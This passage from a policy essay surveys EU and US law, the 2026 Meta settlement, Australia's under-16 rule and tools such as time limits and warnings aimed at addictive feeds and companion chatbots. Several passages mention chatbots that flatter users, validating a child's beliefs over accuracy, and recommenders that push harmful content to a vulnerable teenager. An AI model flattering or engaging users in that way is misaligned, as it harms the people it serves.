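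If the harm comes from misread behaviour or runaway optimisation, claims of malice will therefore probably fail until someone at the company notices it. A negligence claim can succeed earlier if the harm was foreseeable. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) write in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem" from engagement-driven business models. If they are right, a company can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the result. Outside research can also put a company on notice. In 2023, Amnesty International published findings that TikTok's feed could draw children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). After that, it was hard for any company with a similar feed to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

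A company could cite a user's own circumstances as a defence under all three tests, because each requires some link between the company's conduct and the harm. If Ines would have searched for the same videos anyway, the feed didn't cause her relapse. But her earlier illness doesn't defeat her claim if the feed made it substantially worse.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers systems that use certain techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The European Commission's original draft covered only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort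 behaviour. The European Parliament added effects in 2023, which seems to be what a critic of self-taught feeds would want.

The ban is narrower than that phrase suggests, because several conditions must all be met. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the system must, among other things, use techniques that are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The word "purposefully" partly restores the requirement of intent that "effect" removed, so the company could argue that a model with no instruction to manipulate anyone has no purpose. It could also argue that playing dieting videos in plain view is not subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

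The European Commission's *Recital 29*, the official explanation attached to the ban, supports both sides. It says the ban doesn't require anyone to have intended significant harm, but it also says an intention to distort behaviour can't always be presumed when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control. A company would probably say Ines's illness was such a factor.

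Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban on subliminal techniques can apply even when people are aware of a technique but can't resist it. This matters for compulsive use, because people who repeatedly delete an app usually have a fair idea of what it is doing.

Article 5(1)(b) fits Ines's case better. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the objective or the effect of distorting their behaviour, and it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the example of a game that uses AI to work out a child's preferences and then offers unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A feed that learned to use a teenager's eating disorder to keep her engaged is similar, but a court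 would still have to decide whether a system can "exploit" a vulnerability that nobody told it to look for.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids much of this difficulty by regulating what a company does to find and reduce risks. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service", including its algorithms. These risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on minors and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks.

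Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The duties are closer to negligence than her description implies. A platform can breach Article 34 by never looking for a risk, even if nobody has been hurt, while one that looked carefully and took reasonable measures may have complied even if some users were harmed. Article 74 allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but only for intentional or negligent breaches.

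The Commission has used these duties against TikTok, which has 170 million users in the EU (Verfassungsblog, *Just One More Video…*, 2026). In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) describes the case as the first enforcement action to target a platform's harmful architecture rather than illegal content, data protection or competition.

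Another case from November closely resembles Ines's. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed keeps recommending more of what a user has responded to. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission is worried about sequences of videos on sadness, isolation, mental health struggles or body image. The Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess or reduce this risk.

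In Ines's first year, before anyone at the company knows about the harm, this is probably the most useful law in either Europe or the United States. The regulator only has to prove that the company should have examined how its recommender affected teenagers like Ines and didn't. It doesn't have to prove that she would have stayed well with a different feed. Once the staff researcher reports the pattern, the company can cite the report as proof that it assessed the risk. The argument then moves to Article 35 and whether it was reasonable to leave the ranking unchanged, a decision that would be hard to defend.

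The Commission's findings against TikTok and its finding on the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before any final decision. Article 34 also leaves considerable room for dispute over what counts as an adequate assessment. Dittmer, who works on the issue for Amnesty, would prefer binding rules on design to more case-by-case fixes.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

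On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed more specific rules in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. The Commission says the 2005 law predates the "attention economy". Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and September's KIDS Act, on protecting minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet.

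Consumer law normally protects people's decisions to buy things, so it has been awkward to apply to free apps. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal would settle this by clarifying that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". A feature that keeps a user scrolling could then count as distorting their decisions even if they spend no money.

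Article 10 would prohibit interfaces designed or operated in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). "Likely to" makes this a test of probable effects, so no one would have to prove the designer's intent. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including small ones, while the similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the widest cross-border cases. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which the blog considers short for redesigning interfaces across the consumer internet.

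The provision on compulsive use is milder. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some AI interactions can encourage compulsive or excessive use, but mostly just requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% favoured letting consumers opt in.

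Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence to charges of manipulation. Few people are likely to use it, just as few of Meta's users hid like counts when they had to change the setting themselves. The switch also wouldn't help Ines unless it covered the ranking, because she could turn off autoplay and every second video could still be about dieting.

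The proposal also redefines vulnerability. Besides age, disability and credulity, it includes a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Ines would qualify because of her age, but a lonely adult might have trouble showing that their loneliness was grave enough.

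### American laws on feeds and companion chatbots

Several American states have taken a different approach, which is to regulate a defined product without requiring proof of harm in each case.

| Law | Main requirement | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (2024) | No "addictive feed" for a user the company knows is a minor, unless a parent consents | A federal appeals court declined to block most of it in September 2025. From January 2027, as enacted, it also covers users whom a company has not reasonably determined to be adults |
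| New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | No addictive feed for under-18s without a parent's consent | Takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules. The draft rules came out in September 2025 |
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 (2025) | A procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and extra protections for users the operator knows are minors | Took effect in January 2026. Injured users can sue |
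| New York's AI companion law (2025) | A procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts, and regular notices that the user is not talking to a human | Took effect in November 2025. The attorney general enforces it |

In the Californian laws, "knows" refers to the user's age, not the harm. A company that knows Ines is 15 can't defend an addictive feed by saying it didn't know the feed was hurting her. These laws are therefore unusually good at covering harm that nobody planned, and they would apply to her first year on the app as easily as to her second.

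A drawback of the two state laws is that they can regulate only what they define. Both define an addictive feed, roughly, as one that recommends user-generated posts based on information about the viewer or their device. The definition doesn't mention engagement. A feed ranked by a teenager's survey answers would probably count as addictive because it relies on personal data, whereas a chronological feed with no natural end would not. The laws therefore address concerns about personalised ranking much better than concerns about infinite scroll. Both also restrict overnight notifications, which comes closer to addressing critics' objections to design features.

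An earlier version of California's chatbot law would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals and other encouragement to use a chatbot more. This provision closely followed the slot-machine theory, but the legislature removed it. Another Californian bill, AB 1064, would have allowed children to use companion chatbots only if the chatbots were not "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. The bill would have made sycophancy a legal problem even if nobody had trained for it on purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

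At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. This test doesn't depend on intent. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release, especially to children. The inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but their answers could be important in a later case. A company that has described its tests under a legal order will find it hard to claim later that it ran better ones or had never thought about the risk.

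### Whether ranking is a product or publishing

Before considering negligence, an American court often has to decide whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars the claim. Under it, no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another", so the victim of a libel posted on a forum can sue the person who wrote it but not the forum. Plaintiffs in the addiction cases therefore say they are suing over the design of the product, while the companies reply that showing people posts is what a publisher does.

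Mike Masnick has no affection for Meta but takes the companies' side in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026). He argues that a claim about design is really a claim about content, because design features do harm only through what they deliver. If every post on Instagram were a video of paint drying, he says, nobody would be addicted, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design choices and publishing decisions "illusory". Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta made a similar argument when it asked the judge to throw out the K.G.M. verdict, saying that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms.

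Masnick worries more about other online services. Every forum sorts its posts, even if only by "newest first", and every email provider filters spam. Section 230 protects almost nothing if any such choice can support a lawsuit.

The plaintiffs answer that a harm can have two causes. The paint-drying example shows that content is necessary, but not that design is irrelevant. Turning off autoplay reduced Netflix viewing even though the films and programmes were the same. The plaintiffs also say that a company can fix such a feature without reading, removing or judging any posts. They have a precedent in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which parents brought after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The parents blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the case proceed because Snap could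 have made a safer product without changing what users posted.

This answer works well for autoplay and late-night notifications but less well for Ines, because the same ranking method would have done her no harm if it had shown her guitar lessons. Her lawyers would do best to challenge the repetition. A limit on any one subject's share of a feed would have protected her without requiring anyone at the company to form a view about dieting videos. It would also annoy users who want to see only chess, so a jury would have to decide whether it was a reasonable precaution.

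Masnick's argument is stronger for small websites. A hobby forum that sorts posts by date would almost certainly win a negligence case, since it poses little foreseeable danger, but it might run out of money before the case ended. Section 230 is valuable largely because it ends weak cases early. Without it, courts could limit defence costs by requiring plaintiffs to identify at the start a specific feature and a way to fix it without changing the content, though a small site would still have more to prove than it does now.

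Judges disagree about which design claims Section 230 blocks. In a 2023 ruling on federal lawsuits against the same companies, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that it blocked design-defect claims over endless feeds, the timing of notifications and algorithms that promote addictive use, but not claims over weak parental controls or obstacles to deleting an account. The Los Angeles judge in the K.G.M. case let the jury consider the design of the apps as a whole. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit could have settled the matter in August 2026 but let some 2,400 suits proceed without ruling on Section 230.

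### Whether ranking is speech

Companies can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform that selects and arranges posts by its own standards as engaging in expression, much as a newspaper editor does. But it did not decide whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", which may describe much of what Ines sees. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit relied on that open question when it let most of California's addictive-feeds law stand, reasoning that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. It blocked the provision that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

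The two defences are hard to reconcile, because a company that uses both is claiming that its ranking is its own speech under the Constitution but somebody else's under Section 230. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) followed the death of a ten-year-old who had attempted a "blackout challenge" from the app. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, they are not information "provided by another", and Section 230 doesn't cover them. The Fourth Circuit took a different view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), holding that ranking other people's posts is part of publishing them. So far, companies can still find courts that accept each claim.

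Intent creates a similar tension. A company has a good defence to malice if it tells a jury that the algorithm merely followed Ines's clicks and that nobody chose dieting videos for her, but this weakens any claim that the feed expresses the company's views. The critics have the opposite difficulty, because the more evidence they produce that people at the company carefully chose what teenagers would see, the more the feed resembles an editor's work. They can reply that choosing whatever keeps a person watching isn't a message, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether that is right.

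Chatbot companies are more exposed to liability because their own models write the replies, which makes it hard to describe a reply as information provided by someone else. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and let claims about the app's design proceed as claims about a product. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. If other judges follow it, a company whose chatbot learned to flatter a lonely teenager could not defeat a negligence claim by arguing that nobody intended the harm.

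## Protecting users through limits, defaults, age rules and warnings

Locking someone like Ines out of the app at midnight could protect her sleep, whether the ranking, autoplay or her own distress was keeping her up. People can therefore support limits without agreeing on why she fell ill, which courts may take years to decide. But limits work only if she doesn't switch to another app, and she probably will if circumstances explain most harm.

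### What Meta agreed to

The most ambitious limits so far come from the agreement that ended the American states' case against Meta. Ruwitch (2026) reported that the company settled on 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial opened in Oakland, California, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. Texas announced its own settlement, bringing the total to about $18 billion. The main agreement is a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so the states can go back to the judge if Meta breaks it.

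The table lists the main protections for under-18s, as the California Attorney General and Meta (2026) describe them.

| Measure | On by default? | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined | Yes | Exposure |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes | Exposure |
| Notifications muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | Yes | A feature |
| Like and reaction counts hidden | Yes | A feature |
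| Prompts after 15 minutes of unbroken use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Yes | A feature |
| Autoplay switched off | No | A feature |
| A feed that isn't personalised | No | The ranking |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the overnight block. Direct messages are exempt from both, so a teenager can still message a friend overnight. Meta will add up a teenager's time across any extra accounts it detects. A supervising parent can also restore like counts, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's massive settlement with state attorneys general*.

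The agreement took effect on 27 August and gave Meta six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The main limits are therefore due by late February 2027, and nobody yet knows how well they work.

Past experience suggests that the defaults will matter far more than the options. NPR (2026) reported that the states had accused Adam Mosseri of publicly promoting "Take a Break", an Instagram feature that nudged children to close the app, when very few teenagers used it. Naomi Nix reported in the *Washington Post* in January 2024 that, by the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on, and few of the parents involved had changed any settings. If parents never open the settings, the default two-hour limit will stay in place, but their children won't be required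 to use a non-personalised feed.

### What the ranking system can still optimise

The judgment regulates features and exposure much more than ranking. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) objects that Meta can keep collecting behavioural data and using it to learn how to hold people's attention. The non-personalised feed, which EPIC considers the most significant protection against compulsive use, is optional, and none of the announced terms changes what the default feed optimises.

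A time limit does affect the optimiser indirectly. If the limit holds, a new version of the feed that would have kept a teenager scrolling for three hours instead of two brings Meta no extra time, so that version no longer does better in A/B tests. But a version that raises someone's use from 40 minutes to 80 still does. Most teenagers' use of Instagram is probably in that lower range. In a Gallup survey published in 2023, Americans aged 13 to 19 reported spending an average of 0.9 hours a day on it. The limit will mainly affect the heaviest users, who are the most likely to be in trouble, though some of them will be enjoying themselves.

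An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years and can take concerns to the attorneys general. These tests should show whether the overnight block works, but not whether users sleep better. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, which could help answer that question. Teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't, so a trial that randomly varied the limits would be more informative, but neither Meta nor California announced one.

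### Why some of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube

Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". The company has an interest in seeing its rivals restricted too, but the concern is reasonable. In the Gallup survey, teenagers spent 1.9 hours a day on YouTube and 1.5 on TikTok, together about 70% of their 4.8 hours on social media.

About $12.7 billion of Meta's payment is unconditional. The company owes the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, an overnight block and age checks, and each makes a matching payment. Half of the $5.3 billion depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. If they join, Meta's own terms would also tighten, with the overnight block running from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and both the time limit and the block lasting ten years instead of five.

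The daily limit would drop to an hour per app, halving the maximum for someone who uses only Instagram. But a teenager could still spend four hours a day across Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube.

Joining would cost TikTok and YouTube billions of dollars and reduce how much people use them, so the clause gives them little reason to volunteer. It gives the states a stronger reason to sue them, because a settlement with either could also help release money from Meta. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called Meta's decision proof that "the prospect of paying real money works" (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta told investors to expect a charge of about $10 billion. That is less than even the unconditional payment, presumably because the instalments are spread over ten years, and it suggests that Meta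 isn't counting on its rivals to join.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia applied its age rule to the whole industry from the start. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that systematically fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million, which the government plans to double, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty.

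Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. eSafety's surveys found a much smaller change in children's lives. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) compared the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the rule took effect and about three months after.

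| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Used Pinterest, which eSafety had not classed as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |

Most of the children who kept accounts did so without elaborate workarounds. Half said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% said their account listed their age as 16 or over, and 18% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly. Few used a virtual private network or got help from their parents.

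Children reported little change in well-being, offline activities or problematic use, and 65% thought the rule had not affected them. But four in five children were still using the platforms, so these results are weak evidence against age limits and better evidence about how well the rule was enforced. The rule also covers accounts but not viewing, so a child can watch YouTube without logging in, and without the protections that depend on the child's account.

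The survey had no comparison group, but a University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents had a rough one, because some participants were too old for the rule to cover. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and rose among those over 16. If younger teenagers' use would also have risen without the rule, the rule had a somewhat larger effect than the before-and-after figures show. But more than 85% of under-16s in the study still used restricted platforms, some through fake or borrowed accounts.

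Children also used messaging apps and online games more often, and more of them used Pinterest and Reddit. This partly supports Meta's argument about substitution, though messaging a friend may well be better for a child than scrolling. But the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

The most promising results concern the trap in which people stay on an app because everyone else does. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. An age rule can weaken the trap where one family's rule can't, because it also applies to the child's friends. It could do so even before most children leave.

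South Korea's experience with a curfew is discouraging. From 2011 until the end of 2021, the country barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours as Meta's overnight block. Jiyun Choi and colleagues analysed national surveys of adolescents in 2018 and found no practically meaningful effect on internet use, internet addiction or sleep. The law didn't cover most mobile games, so teenagers could still play on their phones. Meta's block applies on phones, but only to two apps.

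### Limits people set for themselves

Adults who want to use an app less mostly have to restrain themselves. Setting their own limits can help. Volunteers who did so in a trial by Allcott and colleagues cut their use by 22 minutes a day, but most of their limits were hard to override, while those built into phones and apps are usually easy to dismiss. TikTok gives teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes, after which they can enter a passcode and carry on. In TikTok's tests, the limit reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to about 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents that Bobby Allyn and colleagues reported on in October 2024. The company had planned to judge the tool partly by whether it improved public trust.

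Making an app slightly less convenient or attractive may do more than a limit that is easy to ignore. Laura Zimmermann and Michael Sobolev tested this in a randomised trial with 112 people, published in 2023. Turning the phone's screen grey reduced screen time immediately, while committing to a time limit reduced it less and more gradually. Neither had an immediate effect on well-being.

An app called one sec makes people wait briefly when they open a distracting app, then asks whether they still want to go in. In a 2023 study, David Grüning and colleagues followed 280 users for six weeks. People backed out 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they were trying to open the apps 37% less often than in the first. The study had no comparison group, and people who install such a tool may be about to cut down anyway. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that the option to back out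 helped most and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to think about their use did not.

These results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which users need a chance to act on reflection rather than impulse. They also explain why a pause before a session may work better than a prompt during one, when the next video is already playing.

A tool that greatly reduces each user's screen time can have little effect on average use if few people adopt it. If 2% of users adopted a tool that saved each of them 22 minutes a day, average use would fall by less than half a minute. TikTok's weak default reduced use by three times as much. But the 2% may be the people who most want to cut down, and 22 minutes could matter a great deal to them. Companies could serve both groups by setting modest defaults for everyone and offering hard-to-break limits to anyone who asks.

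### Warnings and break reminders

A warning leaves the product unchanged and relies on the user to act. A 2025 California law, as enacted, requires social media platforms to show minors a mental health warning each day from January 2027. After three hours' use, the warning must stay on screen for at least 30 seconds. Research on cigarette warnings is somewhat encouraging. In a 2016 trial with 2,149 American smokers, Noel Brewer and colleagues found that 40% of smokers whose packs had pictorial warnings tried to quit within four weeks, compared with 34% of those whose packs had text warnings.

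The wording of a warning matters. Anderson and Wood found that people felt less in control of their Instagram use when prompted to think of it as an addiction. A warning that an app is addictive could therefore discourage the people it is meant to help, while one that explained how to turn off autoplay would at least give them a practical step to take.

Gambling research suggests what to expect from prompts that appear during use. Michael Auer and colleagues studied an online slot machine that began showing a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive plays. Nine times as many sessions ended at that point as before the pop-up was introduced, but these were still only about 1% of the sessions that reached it.

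Chatbot companies have adopted similar reminders. In August 2025, OpenAI began prompting users to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, and California's chatbot law requires a reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors. Someone who role-plays with a chatbot for an hour and a half every night would never reach the three-hour mark. No published trial seems to have tested whether these reminders help people who have tried and failed to cut down.

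Some laws also require reminders that a chatbot isn't human. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that these reminders could hurt lonely users, who usually know this already and may find it painful to be told again. A suggestion to stop for the night is less likely to hurt them, but it is easy to ignore, particularly if the chatbot has just asked another question.

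In late 2025, Character.AI took a much stricter approach: it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, reduced the limit over several weeks and then removed such chats for them altogether. A ban like this can be applied without knowing whether flattery, role-play or loneliness caused the dependence. But it can leave a lonely teenager with nobody to talk to, so gradual withdrawal and a referral to human help are safer than a sudden lockout.

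### Retraining a feed

People who want to keep using a feed often try to improve what it shows them. They press "not interested", skip quickly past unwanted posts, or search for topics they would like to see. Evidence suggests that whether this works depends heavily on how persistent they are.

Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using data from 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a button for rejecting a video and randomly determined which signal, if any, it sent to YouTube. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations compared with sending no signal, while deleting the video from the viewing history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

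Alexander Liu and colleagues got a very different result in 2024 with automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then used a single method to try to get rid of that topic. Pressing "Not interested" worked best and removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage. The accounts pressed the button repeatedly, while a real person might press it once and later watch a similar video. In the researchers' survey of 300 American adults, 44% didn't know the button existed.

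Steering a feed this way can correct a misread preference, but it doesn't change what the system optimises. Instagram also lets users reset their recommendations. If Ines did this, the dieting videos would disappear at first, but they could return if one appeared and she watched it to the end. Both tools also rely on Ines to fix the feed, though she is the person least able to do it.

### Adults, privacy and content

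Maya is an adult, so neither the Meta judgment nor Australia's rule protects her. Leaving adults out is awkward because much of the best evidence that limits reduce unwanted use comes from them. Lawmakers have reason to hesitate, since adults can reasonably object to the state deciding when they may read their friends' posts. A default that Maya could turn off would avoid most of that objection. EPIC proposes that, for users of all ages, platforms should by default personalise feeds using only preferences that users expressly state. Adults could opt in to a feed that used more of their data.

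Age rules also affect the privacy of people they don't restrict, because a company can't identify under-18s without estimating everyone's age. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age. The Meta judgment requires the company to limit the data it collects for age checks, keep it secure and submit to yearly independent audits. EPIC, which is usually wary of such data collection, welcomes these protections. Meta wants app stores to verify ages instead, which would spare people from proving their age to every app but would give Apple and Google a larger role. Estimating age from existing behavioural data avoids collecting documents, but it gives companies another reason to keep that data.

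Limits also reduce the time people spend on a feed without improving what they see. Suppose Ines spends three hours a day on Instagram and half of the videos are about dieting. A two-hour limit cuts her exposure to them from 90 minutes to 60, which may help but hardly solves the problem. If she spent less than two hours a day on Instagram, the limit would do nothing. Defenders of limits can fairly reply that the overnight block protects her sleep whatever she watches, and that platforms can set limits and improve the ranking too. The judgment requires Meta to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, but Ines is unlikely to report videos she watches to the end. If her parents knew what she was watching, they could require the non-personalised feed, which wouldn't select videos to match her obsession.
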